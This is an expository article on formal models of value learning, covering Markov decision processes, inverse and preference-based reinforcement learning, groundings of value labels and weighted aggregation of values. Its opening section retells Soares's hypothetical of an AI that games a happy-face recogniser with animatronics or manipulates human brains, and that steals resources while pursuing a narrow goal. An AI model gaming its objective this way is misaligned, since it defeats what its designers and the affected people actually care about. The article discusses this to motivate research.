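# Formal Models of Value Learning in Sequential Decision-Making Agents

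## Values, preferences and Markov decision processes

Value learning is the attempt to build artificial agents that infer what people care about from evidence, such as the choices people make, instead of following a complete list written in advance by a designer. The subject grew out of concern about very capable machines and borrows most of its formal tools from decision theory, which studies rational preference, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour through numerical feedback. Researchers can use these tools to state what it means for an option to serve a value, how several values yield one ranking, and how that ranking can guide a long series of actions.

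### The value learning problem

No designer can write down everything people care about precisely enough for a machine to act on it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, illustrates this with a superintelligent system whose goal is to find a process that removes cancer cells from the body without harming the patient. That goal is already hard to specify, and it still permits the system to steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Soares also discusses Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then have an intelligent system bring about as many positive emotions as it can. He expects that such a system would mostly manufacture animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. A rule against animatronics would not help much, because the system would still maximise the same count and would switch to another method, such as directly manipulating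 the pleasure centres of human brains. The problem is that when an objective omits some variables, an optimiser often drives them to extreme values, and people may care about those variables too.

Soares suggests training the system instead. Nobody can write a formal criterion for a cat in a video by hand, but engineers can train a recogniser on examples, and a system might learn to rate outcomes in the same way. However, a trained system can learn the wrong thing. Soares retells a parable about a classifier that seemed to find tanks hidden in woodland but had learned to detect brightness, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on one cloudy day and all those without on a sunny one. Examples of happy people could similarly mislead a value learner, since the simplest generalisation from them may be "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness", which includes animatronics.

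*Value learning*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, lists proposals for bringing human values into AI from about 2004 onwards and credits Daniel Dewey with suggesting value learning in 2011. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey objected that a reinforcement learner pursues expected reward, which does not match human goals. He defined "value learners" as agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function (a numerical measure of how good things are), provided that someone specifies what counts as evidence about it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compared value learning to the way children acquire values. The phrase "value learning problem" comes from Soares's technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced it on 29 January 2015, although some later papers date it to 2014.

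Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objected that none of the proposals had satisfactorily defined the human values these agents were supposed to learn. Sotala thought it insufficient to equate a person's values with their preferences, as shown by the pattern of their choices, because this makes each preference a black box. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, but a record of choices does not capture the second desire. It also omits the reasons behind a preference, which people need when circumstances change. For example, American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A model that contained only the old preference could not have been used to infer that landowners would lose little by the change.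 Sotala proposed that values are concepts which people have come to associate with reward and which therefore carry positive or negative feeling, but conceded that this proposal was not yet specific enough to yield new predictions.

Later formal work only partly answers the objection. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) define values broadly as abstract human concepts that guide behaviour. They start from a given set of value labels, bare names such as "efficiency" or "fairness", and a grounding then gives each label a measurable meaning in a particular domain. Such a model accommodates reasons to some extent, since one can ask which value a preference serves, but it does not accommodate desires about one's own desires or values that change over time.

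### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

Whatever an agent evaluates, whether an option, an outcome or a course of action, counts as an entity, and a model needs some way to rank entities. The usual requirement is that the ranking be a weak order. Write A ≼ B for "B is at least as good as A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both, in which case they tie).
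- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.

A traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam has a weak order over the three cities if she also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam. A weak order can include ties.

Philosophers dispute both completeness and transitivity. It is doubtful that a rational person must be able to compare a world in which two more people can read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates the case against transitivity with a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and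 C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. After three exchanges she holds the stamp she started with and has lost thirty cents. The defence assumes that there is always some sum worth paying for a preferred stamp, which critics can reject. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep both conditions by modelling an agent's value system, its overall ranking of entities, as a weak order.

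Numbers make a ranking easier to compute with. A function u represents a weak order if u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. For a finite set of entities, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. The traveller's ranking could become 1 for Amsterdam, 2 for Bangkok and 3 for Cardiff. The numbers 1, 2 and 100 would work equally well, because the numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters.

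Cardinal information also includes the size of the gaps between options. One way to obtain it, due to Ramsey and later to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is to offer lotteries. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so scores of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff describe the same preferences.

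The difference between ordinal and cardinal scores matters whenever scores are added or averaged. Suppose one fair coin toss is between outcomes with ordinal scores of 2 and 4, which average 3, and another is between outcomes with scores of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now has the higher average. Models of value learning routinely add scores across values and along courses of action, so a ranking for each value is not enough. Even cardinal scores do not justify comparisons between people. Two travellers can have identical scores even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

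### Markov decision processes

Choosing a holiday is a single choice, whereas a Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives a small example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The chapter leaves most of the quantities as letters, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

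The two states are a high battery and a low battery. The actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one and, if the battery is low, to go back and recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. After a search that begins with a high battery, the battery is still high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. Waiting leaves it unchanged and recharging restores it to high. A search that begins with a low battery runs it flat with probability 0.4, and somebody then has to rescue and recharge the robot. Each action also brings a reward, a number the agent tries to accumulate: 3 for a search, 1 for a wait, 0 for recharging, and −3 when a search ends in a rescue.

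The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future. If the battery wore out with use, the state would have to include the battery's age as well as whether its charge was "high" or "low".

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as (high, search), (high, search), (low, recharge). The rewards along this trajectory are 3, 3 and 0. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted total for this trajectory is 3 + 2.7 + 0 = 5.7 with γ = 0.9, but only 4.5 with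 γ = 0.5. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), practitioners commonly choose a γ close to 1 so that the agent takes the future into account. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor in the tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted total reward.

Readers who come from ethics should beware of the term "value function". In reinforcement learning it has nothing to do with values such as fairness. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value function of a policy as the discounted reward that an agent can expect to accumulate from a given state if it follows that policy. For the robot that searches when high and recharges when low, with γ = 0.9, the definition gives two equations:

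V(high) = 3 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(high) + 0.2 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

The solution is about 25.4 for a high battery and 22.9 for a low one. The low state has a large "value" even though recharging earns nothing, because the agent can collect cans afterwards. Starting from a high battery, always searching is worth 23.25 and always waiting is worth 10, so recharging is the better policy. Sotala connects this technical sense of "value" to the ordinary one by suggesting that human values are the brain's way of encoding a value function.

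The robot's reward is a single number. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such number. But if people care about several things, somebody must decide how those things trade off before the number can exist. A multi-objective Markov decision process leaves that decision open. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as identical to an ordinary Markov decision process except that each reward is a vector with one entry per objective. The expected return of a policy is then also a vector (*It's a matter of timescale*, 2026).

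Suppose the office staff care about tidiness and quiet, and rewards are written as (tidiness, quiet). A search might earn (3, −2), a wait (1, 0) and a drive back to the charger (0, −1). Without discounting, two searches and a recharge total (6, −5), while three waits total (3, 0). The first trajectory is better for tidiness and the second for quiet, so deciding which is better overall requires a function that turns each vector into a single number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that if this function is a weighted sum, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward.

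### Learning a reward from behaviour or comparisons

So far a designer has supplied the rewards, which value learning tries to avoid. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour. The learner knows the states, actions and transitions, observes an expert, and assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, for some reward function that the learner cannot see. It then looks for a reward function whose best policy would produce the same behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in early work on the method that more than one reward function can fit. Multiplying all the robot's rewards by ten would not change its behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one observed. Practical algorithms therefore add a further criterion to choose among the candidates.

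Preference-based reinforcement learning uses judgements in place of demonstrations. A person sees two trajectories, such as records of two of the robot's shifts, and says which is better. The learner uses many such comparisons to fit a reward function that tends to give the preferred trajectory the higher total, then searches for a policy that earns a high total under that function. The person must be able to tell a better performance from a worse one, but need not be able to do the task.

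### One overall reward or several named values

Researchers have mostly used both methods to learn a single overall reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values. This may not matter for imitation or prediction. Suppose an observer watches an office manager send the robot out to search at every opportunity, and fits a high reward to searching. The observer can use this reward to predict the manager's next decision, but not to tell whether the manager hardly minds noise or minds it a good deal but does not find this robot noisy. A manager of each kind would probably make different decisions if the robot were louder.

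The more ambitious aim is to learn what each named value means and, separately, how much it matters to each person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues pursue it partly because behaviour learned by imitation cannot be explained in terms of ethical principles. It also requires more data: someone must supply the list of value labels, experts must say which of two entities better serves each value, and the learner must observe the choices of every agent whose priorities it is to infer. The agents must also understand the values in roughly the same way, and the researchers admit that they may not. For example, "fairness" can mean balanced give and take to some people and an equal division of work to others.

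It is also unclear whether people have separate values of this kind to be learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect of a thing (such as a building's cost or sustainability), from total preferences, which take everything into account. Many authors think that partial preferences determine total ones. Others, including Payne, Bettman and Johnson, hold that people construct their total preferences when asked for them, and that the framing of the question influences the result. On that view, partial preferences are often rationalisations after the fact, and a learned set of priorities could summarise a person's choices well without describing what led to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesise that their model can represent the results of human deliberation precisely enough for artificial agents to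 use, without claiming that people reason as it does. They leave testing this hypothesis in real-world settings to future work.

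## Grounding: how a value label gets a measurable meaning

Before a model can represent how much each value matters to someone, it needs a way to measure how well an option serves a single value. A grounding provides this by tying each value label to facts about a particular domain.

### Alignment functions

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with a finite set of value labels, V = {v1, ..., vm}, and a set E of entities. What counts as an entity depends on the domain. In route planning the entities could be the routes themselves, while in government they could be the outcomes that policies produce in society. Two definitions follow:

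- A value alignment function for a value v is a function A_v: E → ℝ. It gives each entity a real number for how far the entity promotes or demotes v.
- A grounding function for V is the vector of the alignment functions, G_V = (A_v1, ..., A_vm). It gives each entity one number per value.

An alignment function also ranks the entities with respect to its value: e ≼_v e′ exactly when A_v(e) ≤ A_v(e′).

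The running example is a car trip with two possible routes. The city route is short, but congestion makes the car burn a lot of fuel. The motorway takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. The efficiency score is the negative of the time the trip takes, and the sustainability score is the negative of the fuel it uses.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 |
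| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

The grounding vectors are therefore (−1.8, −2.0) for the city route and (−2.1, −1.2) for the motorway. The city route scores 0.3 higher on efficiency, and the motorway scores 0.8 higher on sustainability. Which route is better overall depends on how the driver combines the two scores.

The scores are negative only because they represent costs. Negative scores do not mean that both routes work against both values, because the definition sets no neutral point. Adding 3 to every efficiency score would make those scores positive without changing their order or the gap between them.

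The definition also formally allows any function from routes to real numbers to be an alignment function for sustainability, including one that counts traffic lights. A good alignment function matches what people mean by "sustainability", and that information has to come from outside the definition. The function chosen in the example is sensible but simplified. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that fuel consumption depends on the type of road and not on driving style, so the scores would be wrong for someone who accelerates hard at every junction.

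### Keeping only the rankings

People may find it easy to say that one route is more sustainable than another and hard to say by how much. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, point out that earlier methods for combining the values of a group required each agent to estimate numerically how well every possible decision served every value. They ask for comparisons instead, and so redefine the alignment of entities with a value v as a weak order ≼_v, and a grounding as a set of weak orders, one for each value. Alignment functions are now only numerical representations of these orders. The researchers assume that people have such functions, but that the functions are unknown or difficult to elicit. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective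 Reinforcement Learning*, use the same ordinal definition for trajectories.

For the car trip, the ordinal grounding specifies only that the city route is more efficient and the motorway is more sustainable. It omits the size of the gaps. If the motorway's sustainability score fell from −1.2 to −1.9, both rankings would stay the same, but its fuel advantage would shrink from 0.8 to 0.1. A driver who accepts a slightly slower trip for a large fuel saving may well refuse it for a tiny one, even though the rankings are identical.

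Rankings are enough when one option is worse than another on every value. A third route with scores of (−2.4, −2.3) would be slower than the city route and burn more fuel, so the driver could reject it from the rankings alone. Most interesting choices require trading one value against another, and for these the ordinal version still needs numerical functions. The learner partly constructs these numbers itself, because many different functions represent the same order.

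### Values as preferences between states

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) scores pairs of states instead of single entities. It models the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A function Prf takes two states, an agent and a value, and returns a number between −1 and 1. If Prf(s, s′) is 0.6 for some agent and value, the agent prefers s′ to s fairly strongly with respect to that value. Zero means indifference, and a negative number means the agent prefers s.

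These preferences must depend on the properties of each state that are relevant to the value. Someone who values equality between men and women should prefer a state where both receive the same salaries, or where maternity and paternity leave are equal. Whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 should make no difference to that preference. Sierra and colleagues leave it to future work to define the exact formula linking properties to preferences.

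Because the agent is one of the inputs, two people can attach different meanings to equality without any change to the model. The definition also allows preferences that an alignment function cannot represent. For example, an agent can prefer s2 to s1, s3 to s2, and s1 to s3, each to degree 0.5. An alignment function would have to score s1 below s2, s2 below s3, and s3 below s1, which is impossible. Philosophers who doubt that rational preferences must be transitive may welcome this freedom, but it is a drawback for anyone who needs a ranking.

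Sierra and colleagues built the definition to evaluate norms, the rules that govern behaviour. A 20% income tax, for example, changes the state that follows payday, because the worker's money rises by only 80% of the salary. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average degree of preference over all the steps on all the paths that are possible under the norm. This average can hide what happens along a path. If the degree of preference is the improvement in how well the relevant properties hold, the gains and losses along a path cancel out, leaving only the difference between the last state and the first. Two paths of equal length with the same beginning and end therefore get the same score, even if one passes through a period of severe inequality.

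Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general function that scores a whole transition, which consists of the first state, the action and the next state. The function can therefore score the act as well as its result. For example, two firefighters might both empty a building, one with calm instructions and the other with threats. If the states record only who is inside, comparing them would miss this difference, which a transition score can capture.

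### Values as norms with an evaluation

An alignment score can show that one action is worse than another, but it does not mark where a bad action becomes forbidden or separate obligatory actions from merely admirable ones. Philosophers such as Urmson and Chisholm argued in the mid-twentieth century that some actions, such as acts of charity, are good without being obligatory. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) wanted a definition that accounted for such actions.

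They define a moral value as a pair ⟨N_v, E_v⟩. N_v is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges some action. E_v is an action evaluation function, which scores actions from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). To be consistent with the norms, E_v must give prohibited actions a negative score and obligatory actions a score of zero or more.

Their example is civility. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can carry the rubbish to a bin, which takes time, or throw it aside, possibly hitting another agent. The single norm prohibits hitting anyone. Using the bin has an evaluation of 1 and hitting someone −1. Throwing the rubbish aside without hitting anyone is permitted but not praiseworthy. An alignment function could put the three actions in the same order with scores of 1, 0 and −1, but those scores would not show that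 only hitting someone is forbidden, or that using the bin goes beyond what the norm requires.

Some of this extra information is lost when the agent has to act. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues count behaviour as ethical only if it complies with every norm and is as praiseworthy as possible, so the agent must use the bin even though no norm obliges it to. They acknowledge that this definition may look too restrictive, but they need it for their mathematical guarantees. To train the agent, they convert the pair into a single reward: −1 for each norm an action violates, plus the action's evaluation if that is positive. The result is an ordinary alignment score again: 1 for using the bin, 0 for throwing the rubbish harmlessly aside and −1 for hitting someone.

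### Values as taxonomies

Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, focus more on the gap between an abstract word and anything a computer can check. They represent a value as a taxonomy, a graph whose arrows run from general concepts to more specific ones and never form a cycle. Label nodes hold concepts such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Property nodes, which can appear only at the bottom, hold conditions that a program can verify. A concept can have more than one parent. For example, "equal treatment" belongs under both "social justice" and "equality".

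Nodes also have an importance, which in their examples runs from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean opposition to a value. The importance of a parent is an average of the importance of its children, so it always falls within their range. When the context changes, a community can keep the same graph and revise the importance of its nodes. Setting a property's importance to zero removes its influence.

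Osman and d'Inverno score a community's behaviour by multiplying the degree to which it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then averaging the results. In their example, the community satisfies one property of importance 1 to degree 0.5 and another of importance 0.5 to degree 0.9, so its score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. Because they divide by the number of properties rather than their total importance, perfect satisfaction of both would score only 0.75. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between communities with different importance settings.

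A taxonomy adds a record of how the abstract value and the measurement are connected. A person can see that a certain property counts because it expresses reciprocity, which is one form of fairness, and can dispute either link. A list of alignment functions has no such structure. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their own model as "flat" for this reason and suggest combining it with taxonomies. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem, because a utility function projects a hierarchy of values onto one dimension and loses much of the information needed to extend those values to new situations.

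A drawback of taxonomies is that the same numbers determine both what fairness means to a community and how much the community cares about it, since the top node inherits its importance from the properties below. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate the two, using the grounding to define what a value means and the value system to define its priority.

### Fairness: one label, two groundings

Osman and d'Inverno developed their example with users of uHelp, an app for finding someone in your social network to help with things like lending chairs for a party or standing in for you at work. The first community, a group of single mothers, understood fairness as balanced give and take because they wanted to avoid greedy members who asked for help and never offered any. A later community supported older people, who would mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. Balanced give and take went against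 that community's values, and its members understood fairness as an equal division of work among the volunteers.

A made-up example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose a group carries out twelve tasks in each of two months. In March, older members make all twelve requests and offer nothing in return, while four volunteers do three tasks each. In April, four people help one another. Two of them each request five tasks and do five, and the other two each request one and do one. March is perfectly fair by the standard of equal workload and very unfair by the standard of give and take, and the reverse is true of April. The two communities would therefore rank the months in opposite orders of fairness.

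A designer could give each community its own grounding, or could replace "fairness" with two labels, "reciprocity" and "equal workload". With two labels, the communities would agree on what each label means and disagree only about how important each one is. Whether people disagree about a value's meaning or its importance therefore depends partly on how finely the designer divides the labels. Members of one community can disagree in the same way, which makes it harder to justify a single grounding for a whole group.

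Meanings can also change once people see the alternatives. In Osman and d'Inverno's account, the single mothers later adopt part of the other community's definition. They give an importance of 0.8 to the requirement that requests for help be proportional to offers, and 0.7 to an even spread of tasks.

People who agree on "balanced give and take" must still choose how to measure it. The app could compare a member's requests with either the number of times she helped or the number of times she offered to help. If it counts only help given, a member who constantly volunteers but is never chosen would eventually lose the right to ask for anything. Counting offers avoids this problem.

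Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the concepts and engineers to write the properties, and mistakes can enter when the properties are written. Their own fairness formula contains one. They describe fairness as not asking for more help than one offers, but the printed condition requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, and the degree of satisfaction rises with this ratio. A member who asked for ten favours and offered one would score very well. The slip is harmless in an illustration and easy to correct, but an agent that maximised this score would encourage the greedy behaviour that the single mothers wanted to prevent.

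### The consequentialism objection

Consequentialist theories judge an action by its consequences, while deontological theories hold that some actions are required or forbidden whatever the consequences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their model "fundamentally consequentialist or utilitarian" because it compares options by their alignment scores and contains no ethical imperatives or virtues. Norms affect the model only through what happens after someone breaks them. An agent that violates a norm may end up in a different state depending on whether others detect and punish the violation. A driver who takes a closed street unnoticed therefore loses nothing, unless the score for some value counts the violation itself. Sierra and colleagues also explicitly assume consequentialism.

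Critics can object that this leaves out duty and misdescribes how people judge. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that fast, automatic intuitions drive most moral judgements, with little conscious calculation of how each option serves a person's values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reply that the model only needs to reproduce the results of deliberation, even if the people it models follow an ethical theory other than utilitarianism.

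The reply is fairly convincing about intuition, because a judgement that one option is fairer than another is equally usable whether it came from a gut feeling or an hour of reflection. But intuitive judgements may not form a complete and transitive ranking. The 2025 paper on societies acknowledges that human preferences may be incomplete at the time of acting, because some values are incommensurable and preferences depend on context, but it still expects software agents to be locally coherent. When a person's preferences are incomplete, the model would not reproduce the result of their deliberation, since it would supply a ranking they did not have.

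Whether a ranking of outcomes can represent duties is a harder question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that bringing about the best one yields the same verdicts, or nearly the same, as the original theory. Douglas Portmore holds that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about which acts are right, a claim that *going algorithmic* quotes as the Deontic Equivalence Thesis. If Portmore is right, a model built on rankings could in principle match the verdicts of someone who believes in duties. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, disagrees, arguing from a precise definition of consequentialism as maximising the good that several sorts of moral theory cannot be recast in this way.

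The choice of entities can affect which option scores best. Suppose a woman thinks she must not lie, even to prevent two other people from lying. If the entities are outcomes and the score counts the lies in each, her one lie scores better than their two. If the entities are her own courses of action, the score can penalise her lies and ignore those told by others. Osman and d'Inverno answer the charge of consequentialism in a similar way. In their model, a property can apply to an action as well as to its outcome, so a designer can specify that lying is never acceptable.

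Even then, other scores can outweigh a given score. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder describes how a consequentializer would translate an absolute ban on lying: each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. An alignment function cannot do this because its outputs are real numbers, which are finite. If the options are limited, a designer can set a penalty for lying that exceeds any possible gain in the other values. But the designer has to know the largest possible gain in advance, and a learner that sees only small gains from lying has no evidence for such a large penalty.

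The civility example has the same weakness. Suppose the agent could put two pieces of rubbish in the bin only by first hitting someone with a third. Its total reward would be −1 + 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 it would get for throwing everything harmlessly aside. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that maximising their reward leads to ethical behaviour, but the proof assumes that some policy breaks no norm and is as praiseworthy as any other, which isn't true here. Researchers can still use rewards to approximate deontology, as Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues note, but an approximation is least reliable when breaking a rule would bring large benefits, which is when people want absolute rules.

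Some results of deliberation are not comparisons. A person may conclude that every available option is wrong, but a ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020) argues that existing strategies for capturing such dilemmas either create them where intuitively there are none or rely on unsupported assumptions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude them by requiring that the norms of a value not contradict one another. The judgement that an act is good but not required is also more than a comparison. Of the four definitions, only theirs, which pairs norms with evaluations, represents this judgement separately.

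How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Reproducing people's choices may be enough for a route planner for ordinary drivers on familiar roads. Reproducing choices is less satisfactory if the model is also supposed to explain behaviour in ethical terms, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues intend. Schroeder argues that the consequentializers' arguments fail, and that this has implications for decision theory and other fields that put non-consequentialist ethics into consequentialist form.

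Suppose a driver always avoids a residential street because she promised the neighbours she would. A learner with only the labels "efficiency" and "sustainability" might fit her choices by inferring that she cares a great deal about saving fuel. Its predictions could be right for months. If roadworks then made every other route long and wasteful, the model would recommend the street she had promised to avoid, and she would still refuse to use it. Adding "keeping promises" as a value label would help, but somebody would first have to know about the promise.

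## Value systems: how several values combine into one ranking

A grounding scores the city route higher for efficiency and the motorway higher for sustainability. Two drivers who agree on every score may still choose different routes because they care about the two values to different degrees, and a value system represents those degrees.

### Definitions

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate an agent's ranking from the numbers that represent it:

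- The value system of an agent j, derived from a grounding function G_V, is a weak order ≼_j over the set of entities.
- An aggregation function f: ℝ^m → ℝ takes one alignment score per value and returns a single number.
- A value system function for j has the form A_f(e) = f(A_v1(e), ..., A_vm(e)) and represents the value system: A_f(e) ≤ A_f(e′) exactly when e ≼_j e′.

The first definition rules out very little, since even an alphabetical list of routes is a weak order. The value system function is more restrictive because its only inputs are the alignment scores, so two entities with the same scores must tie. Suppose a coast road takes as long as the motorway and burns as much fuel, but the driver loves the view of the sea. No function of efficiency and sustainability can rank the coast road higher. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow other considerations to decide between tied options,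 so the driver may still take it. But unless the designer adds a label for the view, it can't make up for even one extra second of driving, all else being equal.

For a finite set of entities, this condition is also sufficient, so if entities with identical scores always tie, some aggregation function represents the ranking. The function need not be sensible. For example, the definition permits f(x, y) = −x − y, which describes a driver who prefers slow and wasteful routes.

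To exclude such cases, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume in their work on sequential decisions that f is a weighted sum with no negative weights, so an agent may be indifferent to a value but may not prefer to demote it. Their 2025 paper on societies restricts f to weighted sums to keep it simple and interpretable, and their 2026 paper on societies makes the weighted sum part of the definition, with every weight strictly between 0 and 1. Strictly positive weights guarantee that an option ranks above another if it is better on one value and no worse on the rest. This can fail when a weight is zero. For example, a driver who gives sustainability no weight is indifferent between two equally fast routes even if one burns twice as much fuel.

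### The driver's calculation

Suppose efficiency is twice as important to the driver as sustainability, so that f(x, y) = 2x + y. The scores are (−1.8, −2.0) for the city route and (−2.1, −1.2) for the motorway, which gives:

City: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The motorway ranks first, even though the city route is more efficient and efficiency has the larger weight. The city route's lead on efficiency counts double but adds only 0.6 to its score, while the motorway's lead on sustainability adds 0.8. A large enough difference on a less important value can therefore outweigh a small difference on a more important one.

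Two value system functions are equivalent over a set of entities if they rank those entities the same way. For example, dividing the weights by three changes the totals to about −1.87 and −1.80 but still ranks the motorway higher. Researchers can therefore require weights to sum to one, as in (2/3, 1/3), without excluding any ranking that non-negative weights can produce, except a tie between all entities.

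Functions are equivalent if they produce the same ranking, so very different functions can be equivalent when there are only two routes. The motorway ranks first whenever the weight on efficiency is less than 8/3 of the weight on sustainability, so a driver with equal weights has the same value system as a driver with weights of 2 and 1, or one who cares only about fuel. Equivalent functions can even have different groundings. If the motorway is also the quieter route, a function of noise alone is equivalent to all of these.

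Adding an option can separate functions that were equivalent. Suppose there is also a ring road with scores of (−1.9, −1.5):

| Route | Total with equal weights (x + y) | Total with double weight on efficiency (2x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| City | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Ring road | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Motorway | −3.3 | −5.4 |

With equal weights the driver still takes the motorway, but with double weight on efficiency she now takes the ring road.

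### Weights depend on units

Suppose the efficiency scores are in hours and somebody converts them to half-hours. The city route now scores −3.6 on efficiency and the motorway −4.2. With the same function, 2x + y, the totals become:

City: 2 × (−3.6) + (−2.0) = −9.2

Motorway: 2 × (−4.2) + (−1.2) = −9.6

The city route now ranks first, although the roads, the car and the weights have not changed. To restore the original ranking, the designer has to halve the weight on efficiency as well as the unit.

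A weight therefore has no meaning apart from the units of the grounding. With time in hours, 2x + y describes a driver who will give up at most two units of sustainability to save an hour. The city route saves 0.3 hours but gives up 0.8 units, or about 2.7 units per hour, so she refuses it. With time in half-hours, x + y describes the same driver, because she will give up at most one unit to save a half-hour. Saying that efficiency is twice as important to her as sustainability is incomplete without the units, which is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that aggregation functions need careful interpretation. For the same reason, two drivers' weights can be compared only if they rest on the same grounding.

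Moving the zero point of a scale is harmless by comparison, because it changes every total by the same amount.

Rescaling each value so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1 removes the units, but it can make the choice between two options depend on a third that would never be chosen. With only the two original routes, the city route becomes (1, 0) and the motorway (0, 1), and the city route wins by 2 to 1. Suppose there is also a scenic route that takes 4.8 hours and burns as much fuel as the city route. The driver would never take it, but it stretches the efficiency scale, so the motorway's rescaled efficiency rises from 0 to 0.9. The motorway's total becomes 2.8 and the city route's stays at 2, so the motorway now wins.

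### Strict priority between values

Another way to avoid units is to rank the values themselves. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) call such a ranking a "value system" in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the term for a ranking of entities. To choose between options, an agent also needs a rule for applying the ranking of values. The strictest rule is lexicographic, which works like alphabetical order. The agent compares two options on the most important value and considers the next value only if they tie.

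A driver who puts efficiency first takes the city route, because its efficiency score of −1.8 is higher than the motorway's −2.1. Her choice would stay the same if hours were converted to half-hours, or if the motorway saved a thousand times as much fuel. If she measures journeys to the second, two routes will almost never tie, so sustainability will almost never affect what she does.

She could soften the rule by treating time differences of less than 0.4 hours as ties, but her preferences might then form a cycle. For example, a country road might score (−2.4, −0.8). She prefers the motorway to the city route because their times are close and the motorway uses less fuel. She prefers the country road to the motorway for the same reason. But she prefers the city route to the country road because it is 0.6 hours faster, which is too large a difference to count as a tie. These preferences are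 not transitive, so they are not a value system.

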